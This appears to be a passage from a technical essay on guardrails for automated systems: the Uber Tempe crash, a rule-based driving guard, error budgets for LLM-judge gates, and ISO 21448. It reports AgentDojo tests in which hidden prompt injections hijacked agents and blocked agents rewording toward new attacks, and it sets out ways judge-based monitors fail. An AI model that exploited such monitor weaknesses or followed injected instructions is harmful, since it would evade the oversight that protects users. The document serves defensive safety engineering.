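Two design choices kept the software from predicting that Herzberg would cross. First, whenever her label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated her as stationary again. Second, its predictions depended on the label: it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane, and that pedestrians would cross only near a crosswalk. It had no category for a person crossing where she did, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

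Uber's third choice was to program the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over, to avoid braking for false alarms. The wait began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

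The main fault in the software was therefore the definition of its predicates. The software needed to determine whether something solid was about to enter the car's path, but it inferred this from the object's type. Discarding the tracking history was a data-handling fault. The one-second wait worked much like a threshold set too high, because it reduced false alarms but increased the risk of misses.

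The timeline contains labels but no confidence scores, so it can't show whether the classifier was calibrated. Better calibration would probably not have been enough, because even perfectly calibrated probabilities for "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" would still have led to a prediction that she would stay still or continue along the next lane.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to drop the one-second wait. When the company replayed the sensor data from the crash through the revised software, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

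### A driving guard that gets its facts from the network it restrains

A newer design avoids part of the Tempe problem by braking for solid objects it can't classify. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) attached a rule-based guard to TFv6, a neural network that drives a simulated car. The network proposes a throttle, brake and steering command. The guard computes limits from five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. It replaces an unsafe command with the nearest one inside those limits.

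Several of the rules work from the highest speed at which the car can still stop within the distance d to a hazard, when it brakes at rate a:

`v_stop = √(2 × a × d)`

With a = 4 m/s² and a stop line 30 metres away, this is about 15.5 m/s, so a car doing 18 m/s has to brake.

The guard takes its inputs from the same pass through the network that produces the command. These include the detected objects, an overhead map of the scene and the planned path. The obstacle rule also uses radar to detect solid objects of any kind on that path. In one test, the network misclassified a painted wall as open road and commanded the car to accelerate towards it, and the guard intervened.

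The main test had 100 short simulated routes with unfamiliar versions of rare hazards, each driven three times.

| Share of routes | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with the road layout | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

These gains are substantial for a guard that needs no training, though some of the counts are small. Pedestrian collisions, for example, fell from about 19 runs to 9. The figures for clean completion without the guard come from a public leaderboard, not from a new run alongside the guarded version, so small differences in setup may account for part of the gain in clean completion.

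The guard increased timeouts by five to eight percentage points. It also slightly reduced clean completions on familiar routes, from 93.3% to 92.3%. On a second benchmark of familiar scenarios, they fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. Sometimes the planner steered into the oncoming lane and the guard found no permitted command, so it stopped the car. The benchmark records that as a timeout, but stopping in front of oncoming traffic on a real road could be dangerous.

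Patiño Idarraga and colleagues state that the corrections are safe only if perception reports the hazard correctly. They held perception fixed and did not deliberately give the guard wrong facts, so the experiments don't show how quickly its protection fails as errors increase. By the formula, if the network places that stop line 50 metres away instead of 30, v_stop becomes 20 m/s, and a car doing 18 m/s gets no instruction to brake, although it needs about 40 metres to stop. If the network reports an obstacle that isn't there, the car stops unnecessarily.

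The guard also takes the planned path from the network. It counts an obstacle only if the obstacle lies within a corridor around that path, and the corridor narrows when the network seems to be steering around something. If the car then fails to follow the path, it may hit an object that the guard dismissed.

Calibration matters most directly in the red-light rule, which weights its limit by the network's confidence that the light is red. When that confidence is low, the rule restricts the car gently instead of requiring a full stop. This avoids sudden braking for lights that aren't there, but if the network gives real red lights a confidence of 0.3 at dusk, the guard will restrain the car too weakly at every one. The paper does not report how well calibrated the network's confidence is.

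Someone crossing as Herzberg did would still be a hard case. The pedestrian rule covers people who are about to enter the road ahead, but it presumably needs the network to recognise them as pedestrians. The radar check needs no label, but it applies only to objects already in the corridor. If the network had labelled her a vehicle, the guard would probably have begun braking when she reached the car's lane, about 1.5 seconds before impact. Braking then, rather than 0.2 seconds before impact, would have greatly reduced the collision speed but might not have prevented the collision.

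## Setting an error budget for the whole guardrail

An organisation that installs a guardrail mostly needs to know how often the whole system will permit something it should have blocked. To set an *error budget*, the organisation decides what total rate of these errors it can accept, and engineers divide that total among the steps an agent takes and the predicates its rules depend on.

The approach comes from fault-tree analysis, which engineers use for aircraft and nuclear plants. A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, such as a crash, and traces it back to basic failures, such as a stuck valve. The analyst adds the probabilities of several failures when any one of them is enough (OR). If all of them must happen together (AND), the probabilities are multiplied, provided the failures are independent. For a guardrail, the unwanted event is an unsafe episode and the basic failures are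 misses and false alarms.

### Dividing 5% over ten steps

Suppose a hospital's assistant carries out tasks of up to ten steps, and at each step it may open a patient's record. The rule is

`PERMIT if PatientConsented OR RequesterIsTreating`

Language-model judges use letters and notes to classify each predicate as true or false. A request is forbidden when both are false, so a false positive on either one wrongly permits it. The hospital accepts wrongful permissions in at most 5% of episodes, where an episode is a complete task. That limit is far too lax for medical records, but it keeps the numbers manageable.

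The first division is by step. It uses the upper Fréchet bound for OR, also called the union bound, which adds up the separate chances:

`P(unsafe episode) ≤ P(error at step 1) + ... + P(error at step 10)`

If each step has at most a 0.5% chance of a wrongful permission, the episode has at most a 5% chance. Each step's 0.5% is then divided between the predicates. On a forbidden request, the chance that at least one of the two judges gives a false alarm is at most the sum of their false-alarm rates, so each judge is allowed a rate of 0.25%. Neither division assumes that errors are independent.

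Ray proves that a gate with one judge can split its error budget across steps. With a budget of δ and H steps, the gate must hold its chance of permitting a violation to δ/H at each step. At 0.5% per step, a ten-step episode stays within a 5% budget, but up to 20% of 40-step episodes could be unsafe. The gate therefore has to stop the assistant at ten steps or apply a stricter per-step limit to longer tasks.

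### How many test cases the budget needs

If a judge's true false-alarm rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a limit of 0.25% with 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a judge with a rate of exactly 0.25% would pass it at most 5% of the time:

`(1 − 0.0025)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9975), or 1,197 cases`

A handy approximation is 3/p, which gives 1,200. The same calculation works at each level of the budget.

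| What the engineers test | Limit | Cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge, on forbidden requests | 0.25% | 1,197 |
| The whole gate, on forbidden requests | 0.5% | 598 |
| Whole episodes | 5% | 59 |

Only forbidden requests count in the first two rows, because a judge cannot give a false alarm on a predicate that is true. If one request in 200 is forbidden, the hospital would have to label about 240,000 random requests to find 1,197 forbidden ones. Its engineers would probably write forbidden requests themselves instead, and those may be easier to recognise than real ones.

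One set of forbidden requests can test both judges, but 95% confidence in each judge's limit gives only 90% confidence that both limits hold. For 95% confidence that both hold, the set has to grow to 1,474 requests.

A test that allows no errors also fails many good judges. A judge with a true error rate of 0.1%, well within its limit, would pass only about 30% of the time. Allowing two errors raises the number of test cases needed to about 2,500, and that judge would still pass only a little over half the time. If the hospital wanted at most 0.1% of episodes to be unsafe instead of 5%, each judge would have to handle about 60,000 forbidden requests without an error.

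### Where the budget is too cautious

Adding up the error rates of the ten steps gives 5%, which is close to the true figure of 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%, if errors are independent. If errors cluster, the sum can be far too high. For example, if a judge misreads one patient's unusual file every time the assistant opens it, the errors fall in the same few episodes, and the share of unsafe episodes could be as low as 0.5%.

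Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, measured the gap between allowed and actual error in a system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Each stage produced a conformal set of possible answers and had a 5% error allowance, for a total of 10%. On average, at least one stage's set omitted the right answer in 7.3% of cases. An engineer can recover part of this gap by measuring how often the stages' errors coincide, but proving the overlap takes a lot of data. When Li combined separate limits for each stage with a measured overlap, the provable limit improved by only 0.6% on average. Auditing the final outcome directly gave a limit 13.7% tighter than the simple sum of the stage limits.

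Subtracting overlaps is also easy to get wrong with three or more classifiers. Suppose three classifiers all fail on the same 1% of cases, so the true rate of at least one failure is 1%. The separate rates add up to 3%, and subtracting the overlap of all three pairs leaves zero. Li proves that subtracting only enough pairwise overlaps to link the classifiers in a chain never underestimates the true rate. Here that means subtracting two overlaps, which gives the correct 1%.

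The budget also treats every step as if the request might be forbidden. If only one request in 200 is forbidden, and errors stay within their limits, at most 0.025% of episodes are unsafe. The assumption makes more sense against an attacker, who can make every request a forbidden one.

Some rules don't need to split the error budget between predicates. Suppose an email rule blocks any message that contains either personal data or trade secrets. A message that contains only personal data gets through only if the personal-data judge misses it, however often the other judge errs. Each judge can therefore have the full 0.5% budget.

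Ray's alternative sets the error budget for the whole episode instead of dividing it by the number of steps. A judge scores each action for the risk of a violation, and the gate blocks actions with high scores. For every calibration episode, the engineer records the lowest score given to any violation, because that violation is the most likely to get through. Conformal calibration then sets a threshold that keeps the average rate of unsafe episodes at or below 5%. To avoid blocking everything, this method needs at least 19 calibration episodes, while a 0.5% limit on each step needs at least 199 violations.

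This requires the stronger assumption that whole episodes are exchangeable with future ones, including their length, their mix of tasks and the way the agent behaves. An upgrade to the agent could break that assumption even if individual forbidden requests still looked the same.

### A margin for changed conditions

All these numbers assume that the test cases resemble the ones the gate will meet. As in worst-case conformal prediction, engineers can allow for a shift by calibrating to a stricter target. If an attacker can raise the chance of permitting a violation by at most η at any threshold, Ray sets the target as follows:

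`target per step = δ/H − η`

The same subtraction works for a benign change, such as a new clinic, if η is the largest rise in errors the change could cause. For the hospital's gate, with 0.5% per step, it gives the following result.

| Largest rise in errors | Target that remains | Forbidden requests needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.2 percentage points | 0.3% | 998 |
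| 0.4 percentage points | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.5 percentage points or more | None | The gate must block everything |

Without a margin, a rise of one percentage point at each step could add ten points to the share of unsafe episodes.

The shifts described earlier, from new data and from Ray's 16 added tokens, were often much larger than this whole allowance. Errors might rise less at a much stricter threshold, but somebody would have to measure that. When the margin exceeds the allowance, the hospital has to accept a looser budget, shorten the tasks, send requests to a person, or replace a judged predicate with a recorded fact.

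A measured worst case is also only the worst of the conditions tested. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reports that none of the earlier work it reviewed on performance targets for automated driving examined whether a target met under one condition is met under another. When a change is foreseeable, testing it directly is simpler than adding a margin. If 598 forbidden requests from the new clinic produce no errors, the hospital has evidence for the 0.5% limit there and doesn't need to estimate how much the error rate would rise.

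### Which predicates deserve the effort

To find the predicates that matter most, an engineer can take labelled proposals, reverse one predicate at a time while keeping the others correct, and count how often the reversal turns a correct block into a wrongful permission. Fault-tree analysts call the corresponding probability Birnbaum importance.

Suppose flipping the answer to "requester is treating the patient" would change the decision from block to allow in 60 of 1,000 proposals, while flipping the answer to "contains personal data" in an email rule would do so in only six, because most recipients are approved. If both judges have the same error rate on those cases, the first judge's errors cause ten times as many wrongful permissions.

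*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar accounting for a chain of language models, in which each model either answers a question or passes it on. If a model answers ten of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its error rate is 20%, but it uses only two percentage points of the budget. The models' contributions add up exactly to the chain's overall error rate because only one model answers each question.

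Removing a judge is often the most valuable change. If the hospital's rota records who is treating whom, software can look that up, and the consent judge can have the full 0.5% error budget. This reduces the test cases it needs from 1,197 to 598.

When both judges have to stay, their shares of the error budget needn't be equal. If a labelled case for one judge costs four times as much as for the other, giving that judge twice the share (0.33% against 0.17%) lowers the total labelling cost by about 10% compared with an equal split.

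### Redundant classifiers

Adding a second judge could meet a strict limit if its errors were independent of the first judge's. Suppose each judge wrongly detects consent in 5% of forbidden requests, and the gate accepts consent only if both detect it. With independent errors, both would be wrong in 0.25% of those requests, which is exactly the allowance.

Li repeats the calculation with a correlation of 0.298, the average measured between the two stages of the traffic system. Both errors then occur together in 1.67% of cases, nearly seven times the allowance. The same correlation slightly helps a system that fails if either error occurs, lowering its chance of failure from 9.75% to 8.33%.

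Using a different model for each stage did not noticeably reduce the correlation between the stages' errors in Li's tests, because some traffic was hard for every model. Multiplying the two judges' error rates in a fault tree because the judges come from different companies would therefore assume an independence that nobody has measured.

To claim a lower error rate for using two judges, engineers have to run both on the same forbidden requests and count the cases that both get wrong. Supporting a joint error rate of 0.25% takes 1,197 cases with no joint errors. A single judge would need the same number of cases to support that rate, but two judges are more likely to pass because an error counts only when both make it.

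### How ISO 21448 divides risk for cars

Carmakers already use a version of an error budget. The 2022 standard ISO 21448 covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken, for example because the sensors or the specification are inadequate. It uses an *acceptance criterion*, which defines a reasonable level of risk, and a *validation target*, a value that testers use to argue that the car meets the criterion.

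*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard's example, automatic emergency braking. A car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. In the example, such braking must therefore be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers already cause, and engineers can add a safety factor to make the limit stricter.

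Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, examine the arithmetic in one of the standard's annexes. It writes the tolerable rate of harm as a product:

`harm rate = rate of dangerous behaviour × P(hazardous situation) × P(nobody can avoid the harm) × P(the harm is severe)`

With invented numbers, suppose the limit is one severe injury per 100 million hours and each of the three probabilities is one in ten. The dangerous behaviour may then happen once per 100,000 hours. The annex's formula for the amount of testing is

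`hours = −ln(1 − confidence) / tolerable rate`

At 95% confidence, this gives about 300,000 hours without an occurrence. The same calculation, three divided by the rate, gave 1,200 test cases for the hospital's judges.

Putze and colleagues find that the annex covers only one dangerous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm, and they propose using the union bound to add up the probabilities of these behaviours. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends continuing the division down to each lowest-level cause and setting a validation target for the matching class of driving scenario.

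In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) derive an allowable perception error rate from a collision target. Human drivers on German motorways have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours. From recordings of motorway traffic, Oboril and colleagues estimate that failing to see the car ahead could cause a severe collision during about 20% of driving time. A target of one such collision per million hours therefore allows one severe perception miss per 200,000 hours.

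The same model, applied to a published laser-sensor detector, gave an estimate of one severe collision every 25 minutes. That estimate is based on 1.4 hours of recordings and assumes that every missed car was standing still. A production car would also combine several sensors. The model multiplies the miss rate by the chance of a dangerous situation as if the two were independent, but heavy rain could increase both.

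Putze and colleagues' other main criticism is that the annex treats probabilities from field data as independent of the car. A car whose route planning favours motorways will meet more lorries, which changes the risk.

### Blocking changes what the agent does next

The dependence is stronger for an AI agent, because the gate's decisions affect what the agent proposes next. After a block, the agent may give up, reword the request or try something else. Ray proves that component tests can't predict which it will do. The proof compares two systems that have the same judge scores and the same behaviour when no gate is present. After a block, one stops safely and the other may propose a new violation.

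Ray also ran a small language-model agent with the gate through AgentDojo's simulated tasks, in 949 episodes per condition. Each episode contained an attack hidden in material the agent read. One version of the gate used a 7-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 0.7, and the other used a 3-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 0.5.

| | No gate | 7-billion judge | 3-billion judge |
|---|---|---|---|
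| Successful attacks | 45 of 949 | 30 of 949 | 4 of 949 |
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Tasks completed | 25% | 24% | 18% |

The stricter gate stopped more than nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls. Blocking that many calls at random would also stop many attacks, so the result is weak evidence that the judge can recognise them. In the office-work tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26% to 16%. The reduction from the milder gate was not statistically significant across the task groups.

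Attacks on the agent with no gate succeeded in 45 of 949 episodes, or 4.7%, so it would have met a 5% budget. But 560 of those episodes were office-work tasks, in which no attack succeeded. In the tasks set in a workplace chat system, attacks succeeded in 24% of episodes. A budget therefore has to hold for each kind of task, because enough safe tasks can keep the overall rate under the limit even when attacks often succeed in others.

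Ray then repeated the 389 episodes from the other three groups, with and without the strict gate. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 episodes, and only with it in five. Ray takes the five as proof that blocking can push an agent into a different attack. Some of the five may be due to chance, since the number of successful attacks without a gate fell from 45 to 38 between the two runs.

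The union bound still holds when blocking changes later proposals, but the test cases may no longer represent the requests the gate receives. An assistant that rewords blocked requests will produce forbidden requests that its engineers never collected for testing. The hospital should therefore test complete episodes with the gate running and count every retry as a step.

A gate can also base its decisions on its earlier scores and blocks. In a two-step model that Ray solved exactly, with unsafe episodes held to 5%, a gate that used this history wrongly blocked an average of 0.55 proposals per episode, compared with 1.14 for the best gate with a fixed threshold.

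### Keeping the budget valid

A guardrail can meet its error budget at launch and exceed it later. ISO 21448 requires carmakers to monitor cars in use and check whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate. The hospital can do the same by auditing a random sample of the requests the gate permitted.

Suppose reviewers label 600 permitted requests a month, and normally about 0.1% of them should have been blocked. An alarm that goes off at three or more errors would give a false warning in about 2% of months. If the error rate rose to 1%, twice the allowance, the alarm would go off in 94% of months.

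This audit measures errors in ordinary traffic, so it can't replace a test on forbidden requests. If only one request in 1,000 were forbidden, a gate that permitted every forbidden request would still look normal in the audit. Engineers can run that test by regularly sending the gate forbidden requests of their own, with the records disconnected.

Alarms that need no labels are faster. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes counting how often a car meets unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to compress and rebuild the training images will rebuild an unfamiliar scene badly, so a poor reconstruction marks a scene as new.

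Li found another signal, empty conformal sets, after moving traffic classifiers to a different network. At least 96% of the sets were empty because no answer had a high enough confidence score to qualify. None of the sets included the right answer, although the classifier's top choice was still right in up to 78% of cases.

An empty set is easy to notice, but a gate that permits an action whenever the rules allow it for every answer in the set would then permit every action, because an empty set contains no answer for which the rules forbid the action. The gate should treat an empty set as "unknown" and raise an alarm. None of these signals would reveal a change in what a label means, so the labelled audits have to continue.

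*CENTRY* (2026) proposes continuously estimating how much of its risk allowance each component is using. It notes that the total can stay within budget even when one component exceeds its share, because another is using less than its own. For the hospital, such an excess would be an early sign that one judge needs attention.

After an alarm, engineers can recalibrate on fresh labels, but they need separate cases to check the result. Trying many versions also weakens the evidence, because one may pass by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the permitted chance of a false pass among the candidate instructions for the judge. With 20 candidates, a 0.25% limit would require 2,394 error-free cases instead of 1,197.

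The hospital should also decide in advance what to do if a model doesn't stay within its share of the error budget. Sun and colleagues test each model in their chain against its share on separate data, and switch to a preset fallback if any model fails. Their guarantee covers the whole procedure, including the fallback, but their main results used a budget that allowed 45% of answers to be wrong, which is far too many for a guardrail. A sensible fallback for the hospital is to send every request that depends on the failed judge to a person, with a separate route for emergencies.

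### Do these numbers give false precision?

A critic could say that a figure such as 0.25% looks scientific but rests on guesses about future data, attackers and the agent's behaviour. The driving precedent partly supports this objection. Putze and colleagues note that ISO 21448's main clauses allow a purely qualitative assessment of risk. Oboril and colleagues warn that their recordings don't adequately represent driving speeds on German motorways, so their perception target could change with better data.

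The usual reply is that a gate with no stated error budget still has one, because it lets through some share of forbidden requests. In the same way, a threshold implies a judgment about how much worse one kind of error is than the other, even if nobody writes it down. With a written budget, a reader can ask why an episode has only ten steps, or who checked that the new clinic's requests resemble the old ones.

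The reply is convincing when the budget is used as a requirement, but much less so when it is used as a forecast. Others can check a statement such as "No errors in 1,197 forbidden requests written by our staff in March". A forecast such as "Fewer than 5% of episodes will be unsafe" also depends on every assumption in the calculation, and an unmeasured shift could make it wrong by a factor of ten.

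The calculation is most useful when it shows that the available data cannot support the error budget. If a military cannot collect 1,197 labelled scenes with a protected site beside the target, in the weather and terrain where its drones will fly, it lacks the evidence to claim a 0.25% miss rate there, however high the threshold in the mission file.
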